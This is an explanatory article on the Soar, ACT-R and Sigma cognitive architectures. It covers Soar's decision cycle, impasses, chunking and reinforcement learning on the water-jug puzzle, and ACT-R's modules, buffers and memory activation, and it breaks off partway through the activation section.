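# Soar, ACT-R and Sigma: how three cognitive architectures model human problem-solving and decision-making

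## What is a cognitive architecture, and what is it meant to explain?

A cognitive architecture is a computer program that implements a theory of the mind's fixed machinery: the kinds of memory it has, the processes that work on those memories, and the ways it learns. To simulate a person doing mental arithmetic or monitoring a radar screen, researchers keep this machinery the same and add the knowledge that each task requires. Psychologists use architectures to explain human behaviour, and computer scientists use them to build software agents and robots that can take on many tasks.

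*A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research* (Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2016) estimates that there are around three hundred cognitive architectures and reviews 84 of them. Soar and ACT-R are the two oldest and most widely used. Sigma is a newer architecture by one of Soar's original creators.

### Architecture, knowledge and goals

The idea of a cognitive architecture comes from computer design. Allen Newell (1927–1992), a founder of artificial intelligence who worked at Carnegie Mellon University, did much to bring it into psychology. *Symbolic architectures for cognition* (Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird, 1989) starts from an ordinary computer, whose processor fetches instructions from memory and carries them out one at a time. The same processor can keep an inventory or play a game, depending on the program in its memory. By analogy, the architecture of the mind corresponds to the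 hardware, and a person's knowledge corresponds to the program.

A *model* is an architecture together with the knowledge and numerical settings for one task. Kotseruba and Tsotsos warn against confusing the two, because a model may have abilities that its architecture lacks. For example, Rosie, a Soar agent, has a perceptual system, but Soar has no built-in way to read physical sensors.

What a person does depends on their current goal as well as their cognitive machinery and knowledge. *An Integrated Theory of the Mind* (Anderson, Bothell and colleagues, 2004) gives the example of someone who sees the numbers 64 and 36 and could add them, subtract them or dial them on a phone. Nothing in the display favours one of these responses, so the choice depends on the person's goal. If the goal is to add, and the person does not already know the sum, the goal also has to guide them through several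 steps, since the display stays the same while the partial results change. Damage to the front of the brain can weaken this control, so a patient who sees a comb may start combing their hair when the situation gives no reason to.

A simplified model of the addition needs three kinds of memory. *Working memory* is the information that the model's rules can currently test. Here it holds the goal and the two numbers. *Procedural memory* holds know-how in the form of production rules. A *production rule* is an if-then unit: when its "if" part matches the contents of working memory, the rule can fire, and its "then" part changes working memory or starts an action. *Declarative memory* holds facts, such as 4 + 6 = 10, which the model retrieves with a cue. The model might run as follows:

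1. If the goal is to add and no column has an answer yet, look up the sum of the ones digits. Declarative memory returns 4 + 6 = 10.
2. If the ones digits sum to ten or more, write the last digit and note a carry. Working memory now holds a 0 and a carry of 1.
3. If the ones column has an answer, look up the sum of the tens digits. Declarative memory returns 6 + 3 = 9.
4. If there is a carry, look up the sum of the carry and the tens total. Declarative memory returns 9 + 1 = 10.
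5. If every column has an answer, put the parts together and say "100".

Change the goal to subtraction and the same digits match different rules. The architecture has not changed in the least.

Declarative memory covers both facts and experiences, which Soar stores separately in *semantic memory* and *episodic memory*. To illustrate this, Laird (2022), in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, asks the reader to imagine the word "WOW", turn it upside down, and say when they last saw the sister of the person it now names. In a Soar agent that does this, rules interpret the instructions and request the rotation, which gives "MOM". Other rules retrieve the mother's sister from semantic memory, and then the most recent meeting with her from episodic memory.

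Newell and colleagues argue that if a person's cognitive architecture worked perfectly, their goal, knowledge and task would be enough to predict their behaviour, since they would simply do whatever their knowledge showed would reach the goal. But real people are slow, forget things, make slips of the tongue and reason badly in regular ways. On this view, much of psychology consists of finding where the architecture itself affects behaviour. A good architecture should therefore produce human limitations as well as abilities, and produce them from the same mechanisms.

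### Problem spaces and the origin of production rules

These systems draw on ideas from the 1950s, when Newell began working with Herbert Simon, a social scientist, and Cliff Shaw, a programmer. Their program, Logic Theorist, produced the first mechanical proof of a theorem in August 1956, according to *In Pursuit of Mind* (Laird and Rosenbloom, 1992). Logic Theorist treated proof as a search. A *state* is one possible situation in a problem, an *operator* is an action that turns one state into another, and the *problem space* consists of the operators and all the states they can produce. Because a problem space is usually far too big to search in full, the program used rules of thumb, or heuristics, to choose among operators.

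In 1957 they started their next program, the General Problem Solver, which applied one method to many kinds of problem. Laird and Rosenbloom explain it with a journey from a university office in Pittsburgh to an office in Menlo Park, California. The program compares the current state with the goal and finds that the largest difference is the distance, more than 2,000 miles. It selects the operator that best reduces that difference, a flight. The traveller must first get to the airport and buy a ticket, so the program treats these as subproblems and works on them in the same way.

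Newell and Simon wanted a theory of human thought, so they checked the program against people who talked aloud while solving puzzles. One puzzle was DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, in which each letter stands for a different digit and D is 5. People did search, and they often reasoned backwards from the goal. But they also moved easily between a rough plan and its details, which the program could not do. Many of their decisions depended on some feature of the current situation and had little to do with the distance to the goal. The choice of problem space mattered too, since the puzzle is easier for someone who also keeps track of the carries and of whether each letter must be odd or even.

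These observations led Newell and Simon to production rules, a notation in which each piece of knowledge applies whenever its own conditions hold. A conventional program instead lists its steps in order. They took the notation from the logician Emil Post, who had used such rules in symbolic logic in the 1940s. Newell and Simon's book *Human Problem Solving* (1972) brought together the search through problem spaces, the talking-aloud studies and the production rules.

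### Newell's case against explaining one effect at a time

A year later, Newell drew on this work to criticize his own field. In *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win*, Newell (1973) commented on a set of papers from a psychology symposium. He thought the papers were excellent, but he worried about whether their findings would ever fit together. He listed 59 phenomena that psychologists were exploring, from the recency effect in memory to the moon illusion, and 24 either-or questions that guided their experiments, such as whether the mind searches memory serially or in parallel. These questions never seemed to get settled. His example was an effect in which people who hear different items in each ear find it easier to report one ear's list and then the other's than to report the items in pairs. The first explanation dated from 1958, and hundreds of papers had followed. A new explanation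 had just appeared in *Science*, and Newell was confident that it would not settle the matter either.

Newell's diagnosis was that people can do the same task by very different methods. He argued that to predict what someone will do, an experimenter has to know the person's goal, the structure of the task and the fixed structure of the person's mental processes. Together these narrow the possible methods to a few, and the experimenter can then find out which one the person used. If the fixed structure of mental processes is unknown, critics can always propose another method that would explain the same data. Averaging over people who use different methods makes things worse, because the average may show a smooth pattern that no individual shows.

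Newell offered three remedies. Psychologists could write complete programs that perform the experimental task, including the part that decides which operation comes next. They could study one complex task, such as chess, in full. Or they could build a single program that performs many small laboratory tasks, taking the instructions for each. Cognitive architectures grew mainly out of the third idea, with production rules deciding which operation comes next, as the first idea required.

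Newell made the case for unified theories of cognition in lectures at Harvard in 1987 and in the book based on them, *Unified Theories of Cognition* (1990). Its central claim was that "it is one mind that minds them all". Even simple acts use perception, memory, decision and movement together, so a theory of only one component leaves too much free to vary. *Précis of Unified theories of cognition* (Newell, 1992) summarises how the book applied Soar, in varying depth, to quick responses, typing, memory, practice, logic puzzles, language and a developmental change in how children solve a balance-beam problem. Newell presented Soar as an example of a unified theory and left room for competitors. In *The Newell Test for a theory of cognition*, Anderson and Lebiere (2003) later turned his lists of requirements into twelve criteria for judging any such theory.

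Cooper and Shallice (1995), in *Soar and the case for unified theories of cognition*, argue that Newell did not adequately answer the difficulties that had troubled the grand psychological theories of the 1930s. They also raise the problem of irrelevant specification. A programmer has to settle many details before a program will run, and some of those details have nothing to do with the psychological claim. They do not think either problem rules out unified theories. Irrelevant specification is still a difficulty for anyone who treats a working model as evidence, since a successful run does not show which parts of the program made it succeed.

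### The three systems and their aims

Soar began in 1982, when Laird and Newell were looking for a single scheme that would cover the general-purpose methods of problem solving. The name came from "state, operator and result". By the summer of 1983, Newell, Laird and Rosenbloom had made it the centre of their research. They first designed it only for practical function, and an early test was to rebuild part of an expert system that configured computers for the Digital Equipment Corporation. It became clear only later how many of its properties suited modelling people. Laird, who has led its later development, says the work has focused mainly on artificial agents, including robots and characters in computer games, although researchers have also used Soar for detailed models of human behaviour.

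ACT-R, short for "adaptive control of thought–rational", has the opposite emphasis. John Anderson, a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon, and his colleagues want it to account for measured human performance in detail, and they link its components to particular brain regions so that they can also test it against brain-imaging results. They also want it to be useful outside the laboratory, for example in explaining how people learn to operate complex equipment. Anderson developed ACT-R from earlier ACT theories that he published from the 1970s onwards, including ACT* in 1983.

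Rosenbloom started Sigma around 2009 at the University of Southern California. In *Paul Rosenbloom on Cognitive Architectures*, an interview from about 2013 with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he describes it as a response to both the strengths and the weaknesses of Soar. He had admired how much the early versions of Soar did with a few mechanisms, but those mechanisms proved too weak to cover all of cognition. Soar's developers responded by adding new modules. Rosenbloom looked for a more general mechanism and chose graphical models, mathematical methods that can handle symbols, probabilities and perceptual signals in one form. He put functionality ahead of matching human data, at least in the near term, and intended to address human data more directly later.

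Soar, ACT-R and Sigma have enough in common that their makers have drawn up a joint outline of the mind, the Common Model of Cognition. The architectures use some terms differently, however, and "chunk" is the most likely to mislead. In ACT-R a chunk is one unit of declarative knowledge, such as the fact that 3 + 4 = 7, while in Soar it is a new production rule created by a learning process called *chunking*. Both uses descend from the psychologist George Miller's 1956 work on how people group items in memory. Newell and Rosenbloom extended the idea to skills around 1980, while trying to explain why people speed up so regularly with practice. A Soar chunk is therefore know-how, and "learned rule" is a clearer name for it.

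### The 50-millisecond step

All three systems work in cycles. Rules match the contents of working memory, the system chooses what to do, working memory changes, and the next cycle begins. Anderson and colleagues assume that a cycle takes about 50 milliseconds (ms), and note that the same minimum emerged in Soar and in two other architectures, EPIC and 3CAPS. Rosenbloom set a target of roughly 50 ms per cycle for Sigma. The systems are related, which weakens this agreement as evidence. ACT-R took much of its treatment of perception and movement from EPIC. At 50 ms each, the five rules used to add 64 and 36 would take about a quarter of a second, plus the time to retrieve facts and speak the answer.

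ACT-R's timing assumptions can be compared with data from an experiment by Schumacher and colleagues, which Anderson and colleagues describe. Participants learned to name the pitch of a tone aloud and to press a key for the position of a mark on a screen. After practising the tasks separately, they took 445 ms on the first and 279 ms on the second. When both signals came at once, they were barely slower, at 456 ms and 283 ms. ACT-R can fire only one rule at a time, but in its model of the experiment the rules for the two tasks are usually ready to fire at different times, because detecting the mark takes 50 ms and detecting the tone takes longer.

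If they did collide, one would wait for the other, and for such well-practised tasks the delay would be at most one cycle. Hazeltine and colleagues later looked for that delay after extensive practice. They found that 50 ms was possible but thought 20 to 40 ms more likely. So 50 ms is about right for a cycle, though perhaps a little high.

### How researchers test a model

To test a model, a researcher first works out what a participant would know about the task and writes that knowledge as rules and facts. The researcher then sets the model's *parameters*, the numbers that control things like how quickly it retrieves a memory. The model goes through the same trials as the participants, often many times because most models include some random variation, and the researcher compares its response times, errors or choices with the participants'. If a theory ties its components to brain regions,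 as ACT-R does, the researcher can also use the timing of each component's activity to predict brain scan results.

Anderson and colleagues report one such test, on data that Pirolli and Anderson published in 1985. Participants practised recognising sentences such as "A hippie was in the park" for ten days. Some people and places appeared in only one sentence, and others in three. Recognition got faster with practice, and it was slower for words that appeared in more sentences. The model predicts the time with a short equation:

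recognition time = *I* + *F*·e^(−*A*)

*A* is the activation of the memory, a number that rises with practice and falls when a word is linked to more facts. *I* is the time needed to read the words and press a key, and *F* converts activation into milliseconds. The researchers estimated *I* at 597 ms and *F* at 890 ms from the data, and the predictions then correlated with the observed times at 0.986. Changing *I* or *F* shifts or stretches the predicted curve but does not affect the correlation, so the match in shape comes from the activation values. The researchers calculated those values with settings from earlier work on the same kind of experiment.

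Two is a small number of parameters to estimate, and many models need more. Researchers disagree about how much a close fit proves when the modeller has chosen some of the values after seeing the data. In his 1973 paper, Newell singled out a stricter procedure from Donald Dansereau's 1969 thesis on how people work out problems like 17 × 638 in their heads. Dansereau's model had at least half a dozen parameters, and he measured each one in a separate small experiment before using the model to predict the multiplication times.

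## How does Soar choose an action, and what does it do when it cannot?

A Soar model selects and applies operators, one at a time, until it reaches its goal. An operator can be a mental step, such as adding two digits, or a physical one, such as turning a robot. Laird explains that Soar chooses between operators, whereas many rule-based systems choose a single rule in each cycle and treat that rule as the action. In Soar, all the rules that match working memory fire in parallel. Some propose operators, some give grounds for choosing among them, and others carry out the selected operator.

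An old puzzle from *Part I* of Soar's official tutorial illustrates the process. It starts with a five-gallon jug and a three-gallon jug, both empty and unmarked, and a well with unlimited water. The goal is to have exactly one gallon in the three-gallon jug. A state is the amount of water in each jug, so 3/0 means three gallons in the larger jug and none in the smaller. The operators are to fill a jug, to empty a jug, and to pour one jug into the other until the first is empty or the second is full. The quickest solution takes four moves: fill the three-gallon jug (0/3), pour it into the five-gallon jug (3/0), fill the three-gallon jug again (3/3), and pour again. The larger jug has room for only two more gallons, so one gallon stays in the smaller jug (5/1).

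### The decision cycle

Soar repeats the same cycle throughout a task:

1. Input. New information from the senses or from long-term memory enters working memory. In the tutorial the jugs exist only inside the program, so nothing arrives from outside.
2. Elaboration. Rules add facts that follow from the current state. One rule subtracts each jug's contents from its capacity to give its free space.
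3. Proposal and evaluation. Some rules propose operators that suit the state, such as filling any jug that has free space. Others compare the proposed operators. Elaboration, proposal and evaluation rules fire as soon as they match, and the phase ends when no more rules match.
4. Selection. A fixed procedure compares the proposals and picks one operator.
5. Application. Rules that test for the selected operator change working memory. After "fill the three-gallon jug", the recorded contents go from zero to three.
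6. Output. Soar sends any commands to the motor system, and the cycle starts again.

The changes that rules make in steps 2 and 3 last only as long as the rules' conditions hold. Once the three-gallon jug is full, it has no free space, so the proposal to fill it disappears. Changes from step 5 stay until another operator alters them, so the water remains in the jug. Soar also keeps comparing operators while it applies the selected one. If the situation changes so that Soar would now select another operator, it drops the current one.

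### How preferences settle the choice

Rules influence the selection by creating *preferences*, which are statements about how good or bad an operator is in the current state. The Soar manual defines these kinds:

| Preference | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Acceptable | The operator is a candidate. |
| Reject | The operator is not a candidate. |
| Better, worse | One operator ranks above or below another named operator. |
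| Best | The operator beats its rivals, unless a rival is also best or ranks as better than it. |
| Worst | Select the operator only if there is no alternative. |
| Indifferent | It makes no difference whether Soar selects this operator or another. |
| Numeric | A number that weights the choice among indifferent operators. |
| Require, prohibit | The goal depends on selecting the operator, or on not selecting it. |

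Soar processes these preferences in a set order. It first looks for a required operator. If there is none, it collects the acceptable operators and removes any that a rule has prohibited or rejected. Next it removes operators that are worse than another candidate, keeps only those marked "best" if there are any, and drops those marked "worst". If the remaining candidates are all indifferent, it picks one at random or according to their numeric values. Because Soar compares operators with each other before it looks for any marked "best", it selects B when A is "best" but B is "better than A".

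Programmers can use preferences to give Soar advice about a task, for example that it is pointless to empty a jug just after filling it. Writing such rules by hand is slow, and researchers have begun using language models to write them. In *NL2GenSym*, Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had one language model write Soar rules from plain descriptions of water-jug puzzles, ran the rules in Soar, and had a second language-model component suggest improvements. The system produced working rules more than 86% of the time. Some were new rules of thumb, and with them Soar solved the puzzles in an average of 1.98 times the minimum number of decision cycles.

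### Impasses and substates

Sometimes the preferences do not lead to a decision, or the selected operator has no effect. Soar calls this an *impasse*, and Laird distinguishes three types:

- No operator proposed. The jug program would reach this impasse at the start if it had no rule for filling jugs, since two empty jugs allow nothing else.
- A tie or conflict. Rules have proposed several operators, and the preferences are too few or contradict each other. They conflict if one rule ranks filling the small jug above filling the large one and another rule ranks them the other way round.
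- Operator unchanged. The same operator stays selected in the next cycle, usually because no rule can apply it. It also happens when a physical action takes several cycles, and then the agent only has to wait.

The manual also describes a rarer impasse, in which rules require two operators at once or both require and prohibit the same one. Adding preferences cannot resolve this impasse, so some of the conflicting ones must be removed.

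A tie occurs when no rule compares two operators, so the agent lacks the knowledge to choose between them. If a rule instead marks them as indifferent, the agent knows that either will do, and Soar picks one. The first version of the tutorial's jug program marks every operator as indifferent and finds the answer by choosing operators at random. The first step in making it plan ahead is to delete those marks, so that Soar reaches a tie.

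When an impasse occurs, Soar creates a *substate*, a temporary workspace linked to the state above it. Rules can read everything in the states above and can propose, select and apply operators in the substate without disturbing the original problem. The same decision cycle runs in every state, so an impasse in a substate can lead to another substate. As soon as a decision becomes possible in a higher state, Soar deletes the substate and everything in it except the results it passed up.

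Substates give Soar several abilities that other systems put in separate modules. When operators tie, the agent can plan by imagining what each one would lead to. If it has no rule for applying an operator, it can retrieve a fact or an earlier experience that fills the gap, or break a large operator into smaller ones. Laird's example is a robot that selects "move block" but has no rule that carries it out directly. In the substate, rules propose "pick up" and then "put down", and each of these leads to another substate with operators for moving, opening and closing the gripper. An agent can also use a substate to work out what an opponent will do.

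Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird (1987), in *SOAR*, called this property universal subgoaling: any decision that causes difficulty can become a goal, and goals arise in no other way. They showed that this mechanism produces many standard search methods, depending on what the agent knows. If the agent can judge how good a state is, it may take the move that improves the state most, a method known as hill climbing. If it can compare a state with the goal and pick an operator that reduces the difference, it behaves like the General Problem Solver.

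### Looking ahead with the jugs

When both jugs are empty (0/0), Soar's rules propose filling the five-gallon jug and filling the three-gallon jug. No rule prefers either one, so Soar reaches a tie and creates a substate. In *Part V*, the Soar tutorial's lesson on planning, a special operator resolves the tie by evaluating the candidates one at a time. No rule can evaluate a candidate in one step, so this operator also leads to an impasse, and Soar creates a second substate. There, rules copy the jugs, apply one of the two fills to the copy, and check the result.

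Suppose that Soar tries the small jug first. The copy now stands at 0/3, which is not the goal, so the search goes on from there. The next decision is a tie as well, and so is every decision along the way:

| State (large/small) | Operators proposed | Operator on the shortest route |
|---|---|---|
| 0/0 | fill large; fill small | fill small |
| 0/3 | fill large; empty small; pour small into large | pour small into large |
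| 3/0 | fill large; fill small; empty large; pour large into small | fill small |
| 3/3 | fill large; empty large; empty small; pour small into large | pour small into large |
| 5/1 | none needed: one gallon in the small jug | |

Each tie opens new substates inside the last. Many branches end quickly because a rule counts a state as a failure if it repeats one already in the stack. For example, emptying the small jug at 0/3 leads back to 0/0, so Soar rejects it. A 1983 definition of the puzzle, reproduced in *Eliciting Problem Specifications via Large Language Models* (2024), had a separate instruction not to undo the previous action, which the test for repeated states makes unnecessary.

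At 5/1 one rule detects the goal and marks the last pour as a success, and another gives that pour a "best" preference, which settles the deepest tie. Soar then goes back up the stack level by level, and each move on the route gets a "best" preference in turn. When the original proposal to fill the small jug gets one, the first tie is settled too, so Soar deletes the remaining substates and fills the small jug in the original state.

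This search does not guarantee the shortest route, because Soar evaluates tied operators in random order and can stop as soon as one of them leads to success. Filling the large jug first also works, but it takes at least six moves. A test that registers only success or failure would not distinguish it from a shorter route.

The architecture creates the impasse and the substate, and rules determine what happens in the substate. Soar comes with a file of general rules for evaluating tied operators. For a new puzzle, the programmer adds a test for the goal and specifies which parts of the situation to copy into the substate. In 1987 Newell and colleagues still listed deliberate planning of the kind other AI systems did among the abilities that Soar lacked. A conventional planner works out a complete sequence of steps before carrying it out. Soar looks ahead only when it lacks the knowledge to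 decide, and it keeps a set of preferences for particular states. These preferences remain useful if something unexpected happens halfway, or if a later problem passes through the same state.

Soar can also abandon its deliberation if the situation changes. In the manual's example, an agent is working out which of two blocks to move when a child throws one out of the window. The proposals change, the impasse disappears, and Soar discards the substate. It learns nothing from the deliberation because it never reached an answer.

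### Chunking: how Soar learns a rule from a substate

Without learning, looking ahead repeats a lot of work. Each success settles only one tie, so after applying the chosen move to the copy, Soar faces the same later ties and has to search again. Chunking prevents this by building a rule whenever a substate passes a result upwards, and that rule will produce the same result directly. *Chunking in Soar* (Laird, Rosenbloom and Newell, 1985) describes chunking as a general mechanism that acquires rules from experience in pursuing goals.

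To find the rule's conditions, Soar works backwards through the substate. For the first move with the jugs, the steps are roughly these:

1. The result is the "best" preference for filling the small jug, which becomes the "then" part of the new rule.
2. Soar finds the rule that created the preference and looks at what it tested. One item was the evaluation "success". That item belonged to the substate, so Soar goes back to the rule that created it.
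3. That rule compared the goal with the final amounts in the copied jugs. The goal comes from the original state, so it becomes a condition. The amounts belonged to the substate, so Soar traces them back through the pours and fills that produced them.
4. The trail ends at the original jugs, with their capacities and their contents. These become conditions too.

Finally, Soar replaces the labels of the particular objects with variables. In English, the learned rule says:

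*If the goal is one gallon in the three-gallon jug, and the three-gallon jug and the five-gallon jug are both empty, and a rule has proposed filling the three-gallon jug, then that operator is best.*

The copies and the imagined pours have gone. The rule connects the situation directly to the choice.

Soar builds such a rule as soon as each result appears, so it learns the last pour first. As it backs out of the stack, it already has the rules for later moves and does not have to repeat the search. These rules also apply once it starts moving water in the original state, so only the first decision of the first run requires a long search. The second run has no impasses. Soar needs five decision cycles, one to set up the empty jugs and four to move the water, and five is the optimum that Yuan and colleagues give for the puzzle.

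How widely a learned rule applies depends on what Soar records. Older versions recorded only the particular values that had matched, so the rules they learned were often very narrow. Laird reports that the developers have completely reimplemented chunking using explanation-based behaviour summarization, a design that Assanie set out in 2022. The new version also records the variables in the original rules and the limits on their values.

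*Procedural Knowledge Learning*, the Soar manual's chapter on chunking, compares the two versions on an agent that does subtraction. One rule from the old version covered a column with 0 above 7 when the next two columns had 0 and 5 on top. The new version's rule covers any column whose top digit is smaller than the bottom one, when the next column has nothing to lend and the one after it does. The old version learned 1,263 rules, and the new one learned eight. Chunking is nevertheless off by default.

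A learned rule can also be too general if the original rules left something unstated. The tutorial gives an example from another puzzle, in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river without the cannibals ever outnumbering the missionaries on either bank. When two of each are on the right bank with the boat, sending one missionary across alone leaves the other with two cannibals, so the look-ahead correctly marks that move as a failure. But the rule for moving people handles missionaries and cannibals separately, and the trace did not record that the boat carried no cannibals. Soar therefore learned to reject any crossing with one missionary, including a missionary and a cannibal together, which is a step in the solution. The programmer had to add a test for how many kinds of passenger were crossing.

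Bad advice also causes trouble. In the same puzzle, a rule that favours states with more people on the far bank speeds up the search when chunking is off. With chunking on, the rule makes performance worse, because its advice is sometimes wrong and Soar turns the wrong decisions into permanent rules.

### Reinforcement learning

Chunking can only store an answer that the agent has worked out. Soar can also learn from rewards, by adjusting numeric preferences. Each of these is a number that a rule attaches to a proposed operator, as an estimate of the reward to expect from it. If several rules give numbers for the same operator, Soar adds them up, and the total is the operator's value, *Q*. After the agent has acted and selected its next operator, Soar changes the value of the previous one by

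*δ* = *α* [*r* + *γQ*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)]

Here *s* and *a* are the earlier state and the operator Soar selected in it, *r* is the reward that followed, and *s*′ and *a*′ are the next state and operator. The learning rate *α* (0.3 by default) sets how far each experience moves the estimate, and the discount rate *γ* (0.9 by default) makes later rewards count for less. The part in square brackets is the difference between what the agent now has reason to expect and what it expected before. This is the Sarsa method. Soar also offers Q-learning, which replaces *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) with the highest value among all the operators proposed in the next state.

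Soar divides the change in an operator's value equally among the rules that contributed to that value. In an example from the manual's *Reinforcement Learning* chapter, two rules give an operator 2.3 and −1, for a total of 1.3. The agent then receives a reward of 1 and selects an operator worth 0.5. The change is 0.3 × (1 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 1.3) = 0.045, so each rule's number rises by 0.0225, to 2.3225 and −0.9775.

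Part VI of the Soar tutorial applies reinforcement learning to the water jugs. It uses 144 rules, one for every combination of operator (fill, empty or pour), jug, and amount of water in each jug. Each rule's value starts at zero, and the agent gets a reward of 10 when it reaches the goal. The first time it succeeds, the value of the last pour rises by 0.3 × 10 = 3, and the values of the earlier moves stay at zero. The next time it takes the same route, the value of the second fill, the move before that pour, rises by 0.3 × 0.9 × 3 = 0.81. Value spreads backwards from the goal one move at a time, and would reach the first move on the fourth run if the agent took the shortest route every time. The tutorial reports a nearly optimal strategy after about five runs.

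The agent also has to try operators that look poor, in case its estimates are wrong. Under one common setting, Soar selects the operator with the highest value 90% of the time and picks at random otherwise.

Numeric preferences come last in the selection procedure, so they matter only when the others leave a choice open. Laird points out that a programmer can therefore write a rule that rejects any move leading to a collision, and the robot can learn from reward among the safe moves. Chunking and reinforcement learning can also work together. An agent can estimate an operator's value by reasoning in a substate, chunking can store the estimate as a rule with a number, and later rewards can adjust the number.

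Chunking assumes that the reasoning in a substate is deterministic, meaning that it would give the same result every time. Soar therefore does not use chunking when numeric preferences decided a choice in the substate, since chance may have played a part. Laird says the developers plan to let Soar keep a rule learned from such reasoning after enough experience shows that the rule is probably correct. For now, an agent that reasons about uncertain outcomes cannot always turn that reasoning into a quick response.

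### Facts, experiences and working memory

In early versions of Soar, rules held all the permanent knowledge. According to the *Introduction* to the Soar manual, the developers added reinforcement learning and two more long-term memories when those versions proved too weak. To retrieve knowledge from either memory, a rule puts a cue, a partial description of what the agent needs, into a buffer in working memory, and the best match appears there for other rules to test.

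*Semantic memory* holds facts about the world and about the agent itself. Given a cue such as "a room with a trash can", it returns everything it holds about the best match. When several facts match, Soar favours those that the agent has used recently or often and those linked to the contents of working memory, a method taken from ACT-R. So "bank" is more likely to retrieve the financial meaning if the agent has just been dealing with money, and the riverside meaning if it is in a canoe. Soar does not learn facts automatically. The programmer can load them from an existing database, or the agent can store them deliberately.

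*Episodic memory* holds the agent's experiences. Soar automatically stores a snapshot of the top state at the end of every decision. When the agent provides a cue describing part of a situation, Soar returns the episode that matches best, with a bias towards recent ones. The agent can then step forwards or backwards from there. With the jugs, an agent that had no rule for pouring could use 3/3 as its cue, recall the last time it poured from that state, and step forward to see that the result was 5/1. That would let it predict the move's result in a substate, and chunking could turn the prediction into a rule. Soar saves space by recording only the changes between episodes, but old episodes take longer to retrieve as the record grows.

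Soar's working memory has no size limit. Laird explains that comparing rules with working memory takes significantly longer as it grows, and this is why Soar keeps its long-term facts elsewhere. The growth slows Soar down but doesn't make it forget. Soar can hold every imagined state of the jugs at once, several substates deep, while a person who tries the puzzle in their head soon forgets how much water was in which jug. A researcher who wants a Soar model to make the same mistake has to add forgetting to the model.

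## How does ACT-R remember facts and choose its next step?

An ACT-R model has very little working memory, just a few *buffers* that each hold one chunk. The model's rules can test only what is in these buffers, so a model of the water-jug puzzle could not keep every imagined state in view the way Soar does. It would have to store earlier states in long-term memory and retrieve them later, which takes time and sometimes fails. Much of the theory therefore concerns which memories a model retrieves and how quickly.

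### Modules, buffers and the two bottlenecks

A chunk is a set of labelled slots with values. *Introduction to ACT R* gives the example of a pet, with the slots name (Fluffy), animal (cat), owner (self) and colour (grey). Each buffer belongs to a *module*, a processor that does one kind of work, such as seeing, moving the hands or searching declarative memory. Rules can read and change the buffers but have no access to the work inside a module. In *Modeling paradigms in ACT-R*, Taatgen, Lebiere and Anderson compare the rules to a switchboard, because a pattern in some buffers leads to a change in others, which starts the corresponding modules.

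Anderson and colleagues defend this arrangement by pointing out that people are aware of the object they are attending to and the fact they have just recalled, but not of everything in their field of view or everything they know.

Using a fact normally takes two rules. The first sends the declarative module a partly filled chunk, such as 4 + 6 = ?. The module looks for a match and puts it in the retrieval buffer, where a second rule can act on it. Seeing an object takes two requests, each made by a separate rule. The first requests a location that fits a description, such as "red" or "at the top", and the visual system returns one such location, chosen at random if several fit. The second requests the object at that location, and a chunk describing it arrives 85 ms later. With 50 ms for each rule, identifying an object takes 185 ms. ACT-R models only what a person attends to and how long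 that takes, not how the eye turns patterns of light into objects.

The manual module works similarly. A rule requests a key press, the module takes 50 to 200 ms to prepare the movement and 50 ms to start it, and the finger takes 100 ms to complete the press.

Modules run at the same time, so a model can search its memory while its hand is moving. Much of the work within a module also happens in parallel. For example, the declarative module compares a request with many memories at once. But Anderson and colleagues build two bottlenecks into the system. Each buffer holds only one chunk, so a model can recall only one fact or identify only one object at a time, and only one rule can fire in each 50 ms cycle.

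Anderson and colleagues also propose a brain region for each component:

| Component | What it handles | Proposed region |
|---|---|---|
| Visual-location buffer | Where an object is | The dorsal ("where") visual pathway |
| Visual-object buffer | What the object is | The ventral ("what") visual pathway |
| Manual buffer | Hand movements | Motor and somatosensory cortex |
| Retrieval buffer | The fact just recalled | Ventrolateral prefrontal cortex |
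| Goal buffer | Current intentions | Dorsolateral prefrontal cortex |
| Imaginal buffer | The current state of the problem | Posterior parietal cortex |
| Production rules | Choosing the next step | Basal ganglia |

The long-term store behind the retrieval buffer is a separate matter, and they place it in the temporal lobes and hippocampus.

In this theory, one cycle is one pass through the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. The cortical areas that correspond to the buffers send signals to the striatum, which recognises patterns. The striatum inhibits parts of the pallidum, which normally holds back the thalamus. When one pattern is selected, the pallidum stops holding back the action that goes with it, and the thalamus passes that action to the cortex.

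Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that the idea of all neural processing passing through the basal ganglia "is simply false", because cortical areas also connect directly with each other. These connections might let a highly practised response bypass the rules, and ACT-R has no mechanism for that.

### Keeping the goal and the problem state

The goal module holds the intention to add 64 and 36 and keeps the person's place through the steps. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, this can mean keeping track of several subgoals. The player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. Using one effective strategy, a player might reason that moving disc 4 to peg C first requires moving disc 3 to peg B, which requires moving disc 2 to peg C, which requires moving disc 1 to peg B. Nothing on the pegs changes during this reasoning, so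 the player must hold the chain of subgoals in mind. Players are slower and less accurate on moves that need more subgoals.

At first a single goal buffer held both the intention and the partial results. According to *ACT-R* (Ritter, Tehranchi and Oury, 2019), the fifth version of the architecture, released in 2001, split it into a smaller goal module and an *imaginal* module, partly to keep inessential information out of goals. *Activity in the fronto-parietal network indicates numerical inductive reasoning beyond calculation* describes the current division, in which the goal module keeps track of intentions and the imaginal module, also called the problem state module, maintains the intermediate information a task requires. When a model adds 64 and 36, the goal buffer might hold "adding, now on the tens column", while the imaginal buffer holds the two numbers, the 0 already worked out and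 the carry.

*An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (Laird, 2022) explains that when a model clears a buffer, the chunk in it goes into declarative memory. A model that works out 4 + 6 by counting therefore remembers the answer without a special rule to store it. If an identical chunk is already there, the two merge and the memory becomes stronger. Laird also notes that many ACT-R models add buffers for particular tasks, such as one that holds intermediate results in language processing. Each addition makes a model easier to build but weakens the claim that a small, fixed working memory explains human limits.

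### Activation: which memories come back, and how fast

Every chunk in declarative memory has an *activation*, which combines how useful the chunk has been in the past with how relevant it is now:

*A* = *B* + Σ *Wⱼ* *Sⱼ*

*B* is the *base level*, which reflects past use. The sum covers the cues in the current context, such as the words in a question. *Wⱼ* is the share of attention that cue *j* receives, usually 1/*n* when there are *n* cues, and *Sⱼ* is the strength of the link between that cue and the chunk. The ACT-R Tutorial's *Activation and Context* (2005) calls this spreading activation, because activation flows from the contents of the goal buffer to related facts in memory.

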